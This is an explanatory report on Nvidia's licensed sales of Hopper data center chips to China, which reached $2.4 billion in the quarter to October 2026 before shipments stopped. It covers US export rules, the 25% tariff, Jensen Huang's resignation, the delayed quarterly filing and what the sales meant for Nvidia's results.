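# Nvidia's licensed Hopper chip sales to China: $2.4 billion in one quarter, then a halt (November 2026)

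## How Nvidia came to sell Hopper chips to China under licence

On November 17, 2026, Nvidia, the American AI chip designer, said it had sold $2.4 billion of Hopper data center products to China under US export licences in the quarter ended October 25. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, added that shipments had stopped. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter includes no such sales, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

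US rules had kept Nvidia's most capable chips out of China since 2022, until President Donald Trump made an exception for one of them, the H200, in December 2025. The exception came with a cap on sales volume, a requirement that the chips be tested in a US laboratory, and a 25% tariff, which Nvidia has ended up paying itself.

### Chips and licences

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Training and running an AI model both consist largely of such calculations. Nvidia sells data center owners GPUs, whole systems built around them, and the networking equipment that links the machines. This Data Center business brought in $107.6 billion of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for the October quarter. "Data Center compute" refers to the processors and systems without the networking equipment.

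Hopper is the generation of data center chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Blackwell followed, and Vera Rubin systems began shipping in 2026, so Hopper is now two generations behind. The H200 is the most capable Hopper chip and can still train and run advanced models. The H20 is a weaker Hopper chip that Nvidia designed for China to stay within US export limits. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes the H200 in Taiwan, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

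An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled product to a named customer abroad. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security handles licences for chips. Its officials may review applications under a "presumption of denial", where they start from a refusal and few companies bother to apply, or under "case-by-case review", where they weigh each application on its facts. A US licence does not oblige the customer to buy or the Chinese authorities to let the goods in, and Nvidia has now twice held licences that produced far fewer sales than they allowed.

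### The first controls and the H20

In the quarterly report it filed in May 2026, Nvidia dates the first restrictions to August 2022, when the US government began to require licences for exports to China of the A100 and the H100, the earliest Hopper chip. Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, starts the history in October 2022, when the Commerce Department issued general controls to keep advanced processors from China's military and surveillance agencies. In October 2023 the department expanded the controls to require licences for chips above certain performance thresholds, including the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had built for Chinese buyers to stay within the 2022 limits. The new rules also applied to exports to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever those companies were.

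The H20 was Nvidia's next attempt to build a chip it could sell in China. Nvidia could sell it without a licence until April 2025, when the US government told the company that this chip needed one too. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. Three months later the Trump administration reversed course, after what Becher describes as intense lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and then chief executive, with meetings at the White House and in Beijing.

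The US government granted licences in August 2025. US officials told Nvidia that they expected the government to receive 15% or more of the revenue from licensed sales, but they never published a regulation requiring it. On its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) on August 27, Nvidia said that some Chinese customers had licences but that it had shipped nothing under them. According to a machine-generated summary of Nvidia's call that November, H20 sales were about $50 million in a quarter when total revenue was $57.0 billion. The summary is a weak source for the exact figure, but even several times that amount would have been a negligible share of revenue.

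### The exception for the H200

Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that the United States would let Nvidia ship the H200 to approved customers in China. The decision followed a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping. In exchange, the US government was to receive a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. Trump gave largely economic reasons. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes him as saying the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers".

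The Commerce Department put the decision into a rule five weeks later. It released the text on January 13, 2026, and the rule took effect when it was published on January 15, so accounts of the date differ. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), cites Trump's December statement as the origin of the change. In it, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

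The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions. It moves exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for chips below two limits. Total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic, must be under 21,000. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can exchange data with its memory, must be under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is under both limits, and so is the MI325X from Nvidia's rival AMD. Blackwell chips remained barred.

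An applicant must then satisfy the department on several counts:

- **Supply at home.** Exports may not delay any order from a customer in the United States, or take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.
- **Volume.** The computing performance exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received of the same product since it went on sale. As every H200 counts for the same performance, that means at most one chip for China for every two delivered in the United States.
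- **Use.** No military or intelligence user may have the chips, or reach them remotely. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must hand over a list of remote users from China, Russia and five other countries.
- **Testing.** Before export, an independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must confirm that the chips perform as the application describes. It may test a sample from each batch.

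Officials review applications that meet all of these conditions, but may still refuse them. The presumption of denial still applied to Chinese companies' operations outside China and to chips sent to China from anywhere other than the United States, so the change was narrower than headlines about an end to the chip ban implied.

The department granted the first H200 licences in February 2026, for what Nvidia called "small amounts" to specific customers. In May the company had still earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would admit the chips. By mid-July the department had approved around 10 Chinese firms, including Tencent and ByteDance, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Reuters also names Alibaba. Kessler told a congressional committee that month that "very few" chips had been shipped. In its August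 filing, Nvidia (2026) reported that Chinese import restrictions had limited its shipments to a fraction of what its licences allowed. Those shipments brought in less than 1% of the quarter's $89.0 billion in Data Center revenue, or under $0.9 billion.

### The 25% tariff

The fee that Trump had announced in December took the legal form of an import duty. A tariff on goods leaving Taiwan for China sounds like something the United States has no means to collect. The export rule supplies the means, because it forces the chips through American customs on the way:

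1. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they enter the United States. Only exports from the United States qualify for the easier review, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains, and the laboratory must do its testing there.
2. On entry, the importer owes a duty of 25% of the chips' value.
3. The laboratory tests its sample, and the exporter sends the certificate to the Commerce Department.
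4. The chips leave for the customer in China. The US government keeps the duty.

Trump imposed the duty by a proclamation of January 14, 2026, which took effect the next day, together with the export rule. The proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), relies on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The duty has the same performance thresholds as the export rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The White House fact sheet on the duty named the H200 and the MI325X, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*. Chips for American data centers, research,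 startups, repairs and public bodies are exempt, so the duty applies mostly to chips bound for other countries.

Importers who re-export goods can often reclaim the duty, a refund known as drawback, but the proclamation rules this out. Another common way to avoid duty is to hold goods in a foreign trade zone, which is outside US customs territory for duty purposes, and re-export them from there. This also appears to be ruled out, because the export rule requires testing inside the customs territory.

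The duty is *ad valorem*, a percentage of the goods' value when they enter the United States. That value may differ from the price the Chinese customer pays. US customs law normally starts from the price in the sale that brings the goods into the country, and the proclamation does not specify which price counts when a chip is sold more than once. If a chip entered at a value of $100 and the Chinese customer paid $150, the 25% duty would be $25, or about 17% of the final price. A quarter of Nvidia's Chinese revenue would therefore be only a guess at the tariff bill.

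Nvidia warned in May 2026 that it might not be able to pass the tariff on to customers. By August it had been unable to pass on any of it, and it did not expect to do so on future sales. Nvidia counts tariffs in its cost of revenue, so the tariff reduces its profit on each licensed chip but not its reported sales.

### Huang's case for selling, and his resignation

Huang had argued for years that the controls would defeat their own purpose. According to Fortune (2025), he complained that restrictions encourage Chinese companies to develop their own chips while shutting American firms out of the market. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding China was "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In its filings, Nvidia argues more specifically that software developers write for the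 chips they have, so a rival with the Chinese market to itself gains developers and customers that it can use to compete with Nvidia elsewhere.

Opponents of the sales want Chinese AI laboratories to have as little computing power as possible, so that the United States keeps its lead, and they regarded the H200 arrangement as a loophole. Both sides can accept that the controls help Chinese chipmakers. They disagree about whether that gain, which builds up over years, outweighs the computing power that Chinese laboratories lack in the meantime. Nvidia's argument may be right, but its commercial interest in the sales is a reason to want evidence from other sources.

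Huang was no longer in charge when the halt became public. On November 12, 2026, five days before the earnings call, the board announced that he had resigned with immediate effect, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns, board of directors announce* (2026). Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive and kept the finance post. On the call, board chair Harvey Jones attributed Huang's departure to the disclosure of "personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct", as quoted in Kerravala's *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026). The New York Times had alleged in late October that Huang had an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, according to Tangermann's *"Diva Down:" Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026).

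### How Nvidia reports a quarter

Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday in January, so the three months to October 25, 2026 are the third quarter of fiscal 2027. Nvidia records a sale in the quarter when control of the goods passes to the buyer, even if the buyer has not started using the chips. Some weeks after a quarter ends, the company publishes a press release with its revenue, margins and profit. Investors compare these with the consensus, the average of analysts' published estimates.

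The release also contains Nvidia's outlook, or guidance, a forecast for the quarter under way. For the first quarter of fiscal 2027, for example, Nvidia forecast revenue of $78.0 billion, plus or minus 2%, and assumed no Data Center compute revenue from China. Such an assumption is more cautious bookkeeping than prediction. Nvidia made it again in August 2026, as Stan noted in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026), and then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter the forecast covered.

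Nvidia publishes written commentary from its finance chief with its results, before holding a conference call. On the call, executives read prepared remarks and then take questions only from financial analysts and institutional investors (Nvidia, 2025). The company "furnishes" the release and the commentary to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, rather than "filing" them. According to Nvidia (2025), this keeps them outside Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act, under which investors can sue over misleading statements in filed documents. General anti-fraud law still applies to the release and the commentary.

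The filed document is the 10-Q, a much longer quarterly report with unaudited accounts, notes and a discussion of risks. A company can file it days after announcing its results or, as Nvidia did in August 2026, on the same afternoon. It often includes details too small for a press release. Nvidia's account of who bears the H200 tariff comes from that August filing.

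## What Nvidia said about China on November 17, 2026

Colette Kress gave the $2.4 billion figure on the earnings call. Bloomberg and Reuters reported it the next day in nearly the same words. Deccan Chronicle carried the Bloomberg story as *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), and AsiaOne carried the Reuters story.

"Our guidance does not have any licenced Hopper data centre products included," Kress told the analysts, according to Reuters, then added that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". Reuters does not say whether she was reading prepared remarks or answering a question. Companies usually vet prepared remarks word by word, so her exact phrasing would be less significant in an improvised answer.

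Nvidia expects revenue of $130.0 billion, plus or minus 3%, in the fourth quarter, which has an extra week. The company is "not assuming any Data Center compute revenue from China". TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* reproduces the press release containing this forecast.

### Two assumptions and a fact

Nvidia therefore made three statements about future business in China that day, and much of the coverage ran them together:

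1. In the release, Nvidia assumed no Data Center compute revenue from China in the fourth quarter.
2. On the call, Kress said the outlook included no licensed Hopper products.
3. She also said that Nvidia was no longer shipping those products to China.

The second statement adds almost nothing to the first. Hopper chips are Data Center compute, so a forecast that assumes no Data Center compute revenue from China already excludes them. The first statement is broader because it also covers any newer processor that the US government might license before the end of January. It does not cover networking equipment or products outside the Data Center business.

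Both are forecast assumptions that Nvidia could keep even while chips were on their way to Chinese customers. The third is a claim about Nvidia's operations on November 17, and whether it was true did not depend on what the company put in its outlook.

Several headlines went further than Kress, who described only the present. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reported a decision about the future, and Technopolis News likewise wrote that Nvidia "will stop selling" the H200. This wording implies that Nvidia chose to stop, but when a company is no longer shipping, its customers or a government may have made that choice instead. The Reuters paraphrase, that there were no current plans for further shipments, also describes an intention that the quoted words do not contain. Betz wrote that Nvidia had left Chinese data center revenue out of its forecast, which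 is slightly too broad because the assumption covers only compute.

Kress's "licensed Hopper" figure could include both H200s and H20s, since both are Hopper chips that need a licence. She did not break the total down, but most of it was probably H200s, which Reuters' sources say Chinese internet companies have received in recent months.

### A forecast of zero was nothing new

Jensen Huang had said in June 2025, and again that October, that Nvidia's forecasts left China out. In each outlook below, Nvidia did as he said and assumed no sales of its licensed data center chips to China.

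| Outlook published | Quarter covered | Total revenue forecast | Licensed China sales that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | To October 26, 2025 | $54 billion | About $50 million (H20) |
| February 2026 | To April 26, 2026 | $78.0 billion | None from H200 licences |
| August 2026 | To October 25, 2026 | $108.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
| November 2026 | To January 31, 2027 | $130.0 billion | Not yet known |

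The first H200 revenue came in the quarter to July 26, 2026, and was under $0.9 billion.

Nvidia's August 2025 forecast shows why the company preferred to assume zero China sales rather than estimate them. It left out the H20, citing "geopolitical issues", but Kress said on the call that H20 sales could reach $5 billion in the quarter if those issues receded, as Fortune reported. Actual sales were roughly 1% of that. If Nvidia had included even half of the $5 billion in its forecast, it would have had to explain a shortfall of more than $2 billion that its factories and sales staff had not caused.

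A year later, Nvidia's forecast was wrong in the opposite direction. In its release of August 26, 2026, Nvidia (2026) forecast revenue of $108.0 billion, plus or minus 2%, and included the same sentence about China that it would repeat word for word in November. Nvidia had already begun delivering H200s by the time of the August release, and Stan remarked that it was odd for a company to ship a product and tell investors to expect nothing from it. The $2.4 billion in sales came in the quarter that this forecast covered.

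So the zero in the November outlook is poor evidence that sales will be zero. Nvidia uses zero for revenue that depends on decisions in Washington and Beijing, which also benefits the company because any sales would exceed the forecast.

In November 2026 Kress paired the zero with the news that shipments had ended. In August 2025 she had paired it with a figure for what might be possible, and in August 2026 Nvidia had published it while shipments were under way. The sentence about China is identical in the two 2026 press releases, so someone who read only those could not have told whether Nvidia was still shipping. Kress's remark on the call is a much better reason than the zero to expect little or no licensed revenue in the quarter to January.

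Even so, Nvidia could repeat the $2.4 billion in sales and still be within its forecast range, because the 3% margin on $130.0 billion is $3.9 billion in either direction.

### What Kress left open

She did not explain why Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips or say whether the halt would be permanent, according to AsiaOne. Reported Chinese import restrictions and new US export rules issued the day before the call are possible explanations, but she did not offer either one.

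She gave no date either. Nvidia's fourth quarter had begun on October 26, more than three weeks before she spoke. The outlook would probably have included any significant revenue from licensed chips in those weeks, so sales seem to have largely stopped by about the end of October. The August forecast makes this inference less certain. Nvidia published it a month into the third quarter and still assumed no revenue from these chips, so either all of the $2.4 billion came after August 26 or the company left out sales it already knew about.

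The Reuters report includes no customer names or chip count from Kress. Reuters relies on its own earlier reporting for those details, citing people familiar with the matter. Without a chip count or price, the $2.4 billion can't be converted into the amount of computing power that reached China, which is what both supporters and opponents of the sales care about most.

The H20 restrictions had left Nvidia with unusable stock and a $4.5 billion charge. It is unclear whether the end of H200 shipments also left it with unsold chips. Nvidia's inventories rose from $21.4 billion in January to $31.6 billion on July 26, 2026, but that total covers all its products and so gives little indication of how much H200 stock it held.

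Gross margin is better evidence of whether Nvidia wrote down Hopper stock. It is the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods, and write-downs of stock reduce it. In the quarter of the H20 charge, it was 60.5%, calculated from figures in Nvidia's August 2026 release. On November 17, Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the October 2026 quarter, above its forecast of 73.5% to 74.5%. A charge of $4.5 billion would have lowered that margin by almost four percentage points. A Hopper write-down of that size in the October quarter is therefore unlikely, though there could easily have been a smaller one. A later write-down is also possible, since Nvidia forecast a margin of only 71.0% to 72.0% for the fourth quarter and its outlook does not give a cause.

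Nvidia may be less exposed than it was in 2025. The H20 was only for China, but the H200 is a standard product that Nvidia also sells elsewhere, so it could in principle redirect chips that China does not take. It is unclear how easily it could do so, since Hopper is now two generations old.

### A board committee for national security

On the same day, Nvidia announced a new board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and global trade risk, according to Technopolis News. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's first chair, said the board recognizes that national security is "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle.

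Jones was describing changes in the market that Nvidia operates in, which could mean Chinese import policy as easily as American export rules. The remark does not establish that the halt came from the board shutting down a business that its departed chief executive had championed.

The committee may matter more for what happens next. Huang had personally lobbied for the H200 exception and brokered the arrangement with President Trump. But if Nvidia wants to resume licensed sales, a group of directors whose remit includes export controls will presumably examine the plan first. The board is also conducting an independent investigation, opened on November 8, into Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, and into whether anyone broke export control rules.

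### The missing quarterly report

Nvidia's quarterly report, the 10-Q, would normally partly fill many of the gaps in Kress's account. In its August 10-Q, Nvidia disclosed how small its licensed shipments were, why they were small, and who was paying the tariff. The 10-Q for the October quarter should update those points and cover inventory and purchase commitments in more detail than a press release does.

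Nvidia normally files its quarterly report, the 10-Q, on the day it announces its results. This time, a footnote to the finance chief's commentary said "We plan to file our 10-Q in the coming weeks" and directed investors to a supplement of additional financial information on Nvidia's website. The last such delay, in May 2024, lasted a week. The site footnoted*, which follows company filings, discussed the footnote in *Nvidia breaks its cycle…* (2026). It guessed that Nvidia was rewriting its risk factors and adding language about lawsuits and investigations. It based this partly on the extensive changes Nvidia had already made to the standard cautions that accompany its forecasts.

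On December 1, Kress told a UBS conference that Nvidia was "well into completing our 10-Q". On December 4, the day it was due, Nvidia notified the Securities and Exchange Commission that the report would be late. The company had not missed a quarterly deadline since September 2006, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). Nvidia said the delay was partly because of Huang's December 3 testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, as Combs (2026) reported in *Nvidia misses SEC filing deadline*.

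In the notice, Nvidia disclosed material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting. A material weakness is a flaw in a company's checks serious enough that a significant error in its accounts could go unnoticed. Nvidia attributed the weaknesses to senior managers who had failed to set an appropriate tone and had not reported relationships that its conflict-of-interest policy required them to report. Staff had also failed to pass on hotline reports, according to *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan*, in the newsletter Second Order by TKN (2026).

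Nvidia also withdrew its conclusions that its controls were sound. The withdrawal covers the annual report for the year to January 25, 2026, and the May and August quarterly reports, in which the company described its H200 licences and shipments. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses* (2026), investors should also no longer rely on the opinion of Nvidia's auditor, PwC, about those controls.

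The $2.4 billion figure now rests on an executive's statement on a call. Nvidia has not filed the report that would ordinarily follow within hours, and it has withdrawn its assessment of its own controls. That withdrawal is not a restatement of revenue, and a company with poor controls can still report the right number. The figure is still the best available, and nothing has emerged that contradicts it.

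One item in the notice could relate more directly to licensed sales. Nvidia is re-evaluating certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan to determine whether they complied with US rules and whether its accounts are affected. The review could include the licensed H200s, which are first shipped from Taiwan, but it could also be limited to Nvidia's newer and more tightly controlled chips, which come from there too. Second Order by TKN argues that every reason Nvidia gave for the delay concerns how chips leave Taiwan, but this is a stretch for one of those reasons, managers' failure to declare their relationships.

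Nvidia had still not filed its 10-Q on December 7. It has said it intends to file within the five-calendar-day extension for quarterly reports, which ends on December 9.

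## How much $2.4 billion mattered to Nvidia's results

Based on figures in Nvidia's press releases, the $2.4 billion in licensed sales made up 2.1% of the quarter's $115.8 billion in revenue and 2.2% of its $107.6 billion in Data Center revenue. Nvidia's revenue averaged about $1.27 billion a day over the 91-day quarter, so the licensed sales equaled slightly less than two days of revenue.

The licensed sales were also small compared with Nvidia's other lines. Edge Computing, the segment that includes chips for PCs, cars and robots, brought in $8.2 billion (Wraight, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*, 2026). In August, Kress expected Vera Rubin systems to make up about 20% of the quarter's Data Center revenue (FactSet transcript, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). That would be about $21.5 billion, or nine times the licensed sales.

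The $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China was large for Hopper, though. A year earlier, in the quarter to October 2025, the whole Hopper platform had brought in only about $2 billion worldwide, according to VectorShift's summary of that quarter's call.

The licensed sales also pushed Nvidia's year-on-year revenue growth above 100%. Revenue rose 103%, from $57.0 billion to $115.8 billion. Without licensed China sales in either quarter ($2.4 billion in 2026 and about $50 million in 2025), it would have risen 99%, from $56.95 billion to $113.4 billion. Growth from the previous quarter would have been 18% or 19% instead of 20%, depending on how far below $0.9 billion that quarter's licensed sales were.

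### Share of the surprise

The licensed sales were a much larger part of the amount by which Nvidia beat expectations than of its total revenue. Revenue exceeded the $108.0 billion midpoint of Nvidia's own forecast by $7.8 billion and the consensus of $109.1 billion by $6.7 billion. The licensed sales equal about 31% of the first gap and 36% of the second.

Those percentages measure China's contribution only if the forecasts excluded licensed sales. Nvidia's own forecast excluded them, so the 31% is arithmetically sound.

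The 36% is less certain and is best read as a ceiling. Before Nvidia published its August forecast, which left out China, analysts had expected $105.4 billion for the October quarter (S&P Global, 2026). After the forecast, they raised their estimates to slightly above Nvidia's midpoint. Some may have added licensed sales, since Kress had just told them that H200s were reaching China. If the whole $1.1 billion by which the consensus exceeded the midpoint was expected Chinese revenue, only $1.3 billion of the licensed sales came as a surprise, or 19% of the gap.

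Nvidia would have beaten both numbers anyway. Without the licensed sales, its revenue of $113.4 billion would still have been $3.2 billion above the top of its forecast range. What the licensed sales may explain is why the beat was bigger than in some earlier quarters:

| Quarter ended | Forecast midpoint | Revenue | Revenue above forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $54.0 billion | $57.0 billion | 5.6% |
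| April 2026 | $78.0 billion | $81.6 billion | 4.6% |
| October 2026 | $108.0 billion | $115.8 billion | 7.2% |
| October 2026, without licensed China sales | $108.0 billion | $113.4 billion | 5.0% |

Nvidia had almost no licensed revenue from China in the two earlier quarters. Without the $2.4 billion, the October 2026 result falls between the results for those quarters. Three quarters are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that the rest of the business beat its forecast by a fairly ordinary amount.

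### Growth into the fourth quarter

Nvidia's outlook of $130.0 billion is 12.3% above its third-quarter revenue. That comparison understates the growth Nvidia expects from the rest of its business, because the third quarter included $2.4 billion of licensed China sales and the outlook includes none. Without those sales, third-quarter revenue was $113.4 billion, and the outlook implies growth of 14.6%.

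Both percentages flatter the fourth quarter, because it has 14 weeks and the third had 13. Revenue per week is a fairer comparison:

| | Revenue | Weeks | Revenue per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter | $115.8 billion | 13 | $8.91 billion |
| Third quarter, without licensed China sales | $113.4 billion | 13 | $8.72 billion |
| Fourth-quarter outlook | $130.0 billion | 14 | $9.29 billion |

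On this basis Nvidia expects growth of about 4.2%, or 6.5% without the licensed sales. The calculation treats all weeks as equal, but they may not be, because Nvidia's shipments depend on when parts arrive and customers are ready. Even so, the extra week is worth $9.29 billion by this calculation, nearly four times the licensed sales.

Nvidia's August forecast was also about 12% above the previous quarter's revenue, but both of those quarters had 13 weeks. Forecast weekly growth therefore fell from about 12% in August to about 4% in November. The missing licensed sales account for roughly two of those eight percentage points, so most of the slowdown has other causes.

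These growth rates are imprecise because the revenue outlook is plus or minus 3%, a range of $126.1 billion to $133.9 billion. That is $3.9 billion in either direction, more than the lost sales. Before any adjustment for China, weekly growth would be 1.1% at the bottom of the range and 7.4% at the top.

### Gross margin and profit

Nvidia also expects its gross margin to fall from 74.9% in the third quarter to between 71.0% and 72.0% in the fourth. The 74.9% is a non-GAAP figure that leaves out some acquisition costs, and the margin under standard accounting rules was 74.8%.

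The forecast appeared in the same release as the assumption of no Chinese compute revenue, but in August, while it was still shipping H200s, Nvidia had given a different reason for the decline in margins. Kress told analysts then that she expected margins to "bottom in Q4 in the 71% to 72% range" because memory prices had risen more than the company had expected. AI systems need a lot of memory, and she attributed the shortage largely to the AI building boom. She expected margins to recover to between 72% and 73% in fiscal 2028, once Nvidia's price increases took effect. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* also attributes the decline to memory prices.

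Nvidia gave the same range in November as it had in August, before it announced the halt. A large write-down of unsold Hopper chips is therefore a less likely explanation for the low forecast.

If anything, the end of licensed sales should raise the margin slightly. Kress said in August that Hopper shipments were "dilutive to corporate gross margins", meaning Nvidia kept less of each dollar from them than from its average sale. The 25% tariff probably explains much of the difference. If a chip's customs value equals its selling price, the tariff is a quarter of the revenue, so Nvidia's margin on that chip could be no higher than 75%, about its company-wide average, even if the chip cost nothing to make. A lower customs value would reduce the tariff, but Nvidia would still pay for the chip, its memory and its testing.

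Nvidia has not published its margin on the licensed sales, so their effect on profit can only be bounded. Suppose the margin was 50%:

1. Total gross profit was 74.9% of $115.8 billion, or $86.7 billion.
2. The licensed sales contributed half of $2.4 billion, or $1.2 billion.
3. The rest of the business therefore made $85.5 billion on revenue of $113.4 billion, a margin of 75.4%.

In this example, the licensed sales lowered Nvidia's overall margin by half a percentage point. The 50% margin is only an illustration, but sales at any margin below the average would also lower it.

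The average gross margin also puts an upper limit on Nvidia's profit from these sales. If the October shipments still had a below-average margin, they brought in less than $1.8 billion of gross profit, about 2% of Nvidia's total. After tax at 17%, the midpoint of Nvidia's forecast range for the year, that is at most six cents of its reported non-GAAP earnings per share of $2.68.

Memory prices are a bigger problem for Nvidia's profits than the halt in licensed sales to China. A fall in gross margin from 74.9% to 71.5% on revenue of $130.0 billion reduces gross profit by $4.4 billion, nearly twice the $2.4 billion in revenue from the licensed sales.

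### Nvidia's earlier sales in China

Nvidia's revenue from China was about $17 billion in fiscal 2025, an average of about $4.3 billion a quarter. That fiscal year ended in January 2025, three months before the US government required a licence for the H20. The $2.4 billion therefore looks like a return to a little over half the old level.

The two figures cover different products. The $17 billion comes from the geographic breakdown in Nvidia's annual report, which counts all products, including gaming chips and networking equipment, sold to customers with billing addresses in China or Hong Kong. The $2.4 billion counts only licensed Hopper data center products. Data center chips made up only part of the $17 billion, so licensed sales in the October quarter were closer to the earlier level of data center chip sales than "a little over half" suggests. The size of the difference depends on how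 much of the $17 billion came from other products.

The drop in China's share of Nvidia's revenue also overstates how far sales there fell. China's share was about 13% in fiscal 2025, and licensed sales were 2.1% of revenue in the October quarter, but most of that drop comes from Nvidia's growth elsewhere. Nvidia's revenue for all of fiscal 2025 was $130.5 billion, almost exactly what it now expects in a single quarter. If Nvidia had still been selling $4.3 billion of products a quarter to China, those sales would have made up less than 4% of its revenue.

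Past sales are also a poor guide to how much Nvidia could have sold without restrictions. In November 2025, Huang estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift. Four quarters at $2.4 billion would total $9.6 billion, about a fifth of that. But Huang was arguing for access to the market at the time, and he had in mind more competitive products than the H20.

Unfilled orders from licensed customers would be a better measure of lost sales, but Nvidia has not published them. Even orders would be an imperfect measure, because some of the missing revenue might have gone to Chinese chipmakers anyway. In the same November call, Nvidia said that large H20 purchases had not materialised, citing geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

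### Whether other buyers can replace the sales

Losing a Chinese customer costs Nvidia much less if someone else will buy the same chip, or if its suppliers can use the capacity to make a different one. Nvidia probably has other buyers. In August, Kress expected revenue to grow by about 70% in fiscal 2028 and supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of that year. She said customers' forecasts pointed to faster growth than Nvidia could supply.

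If Nvidia could have sold the same capacity to other customers, some of the $2.4 billion would have come in anyway. China would then have added less than $2.4 billion to Nvidia's results, and the licensed sales would have caused less than 31% of the gap between its revenue and its forecast. Nvidia might also have earned more from other customers, since chips for American data centers are exempt from the tariff it had to absorb on the licensed sales.

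The export licences, however, required that sales to China not reduce American supply. If Nvidia met that condition, the H200s for China used capacity that its American customers did not need, and ending the sales should free up little that they want. Buyers in other countries, whom the condition does not protect, might still take the chips. A general shortage of Nvidia products is also weak evidence of demand for the H200, because customers waiting for Vera Rubin systems may not accept the older chip.

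Nvidia's inventories rose by about another $8 billion during the quarter, to $39.7 billion on October 25, according to Wraight. The increase may reflect preparations for the Vera Rubin launch, which Kress had cited to explain the previous quarter's increase, rather than unsold H200s.

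## Where the chips went and why shipments stopped

At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion buys about 89,000 H200s. Nvidia has not published the price or the number of chips. Other details come from a US official's July testimony and from news reports that mostly rely on unnamed sources. According to those reports, some tens of thousands of H200s had entered mainland China by early November, and about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia's reported sales are far too small to account for that stockpile.

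The cause of the halt is also uncertain. Chinese import limits are the best-documented obstacle, but they were already in force when Nvidia earned the $2.4 billion.

### How many chips $2.4 billion buys

The $27,000 price appears in Prior (2026), in *$5.4 Billion In Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) Chips Sit Idle In Hong Kong*, which gives no source for it. The number of chips changes a good deal with the price:

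| Price per H200 | Chips for $2.4 billion |
|---|---|
| $20,000 | 120,000 |
| $27,000 | 89,000 |
| $35,000 | 69,000 |
| $62,000 | 39,000 |

The last price is roughly what one university in mainland China agreed to pay. Its October 21 procurement result listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $62,000 at seven yuan to the dollar, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). This price is a poor guide to what Nvidia charges, because dealers add their own margins and H200s are scarce on the mainland. An internet company ordering 10,000 chips would also expect to pay much less per chip than a university buying two.

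The calculation also assumes that Nvidia sold only H200 chips. Kress's category, licensed Hopper products, could include the cheaper H20, which would raise the count. It could also include complete boards or servers, which would lower the count because part of the money pays for other components. A range of 70,000 to 120,000 chips is reasonable only if $27,000 is roughly the right price.

### Other counts of the chips

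Jeffrey Kessler, the US export control chief, gave the only official account of deliveries. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). He called the quantity "trivial" but gave no number, and his description covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, as Quaggin reported. His department issues the licences, so he was in a good position to know, but he was also defending the policy to lawmakers, some of whom would have preferred no sales.

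His testimony is consistent with the $2.4 billion in sales because he spoke 13 days before the October quarter began. It also fits Nvidia's August filing. Licensed sales in the quarter to July 26 were under $0.9 billion, or at most about 33,000 chips at $27,000 each.

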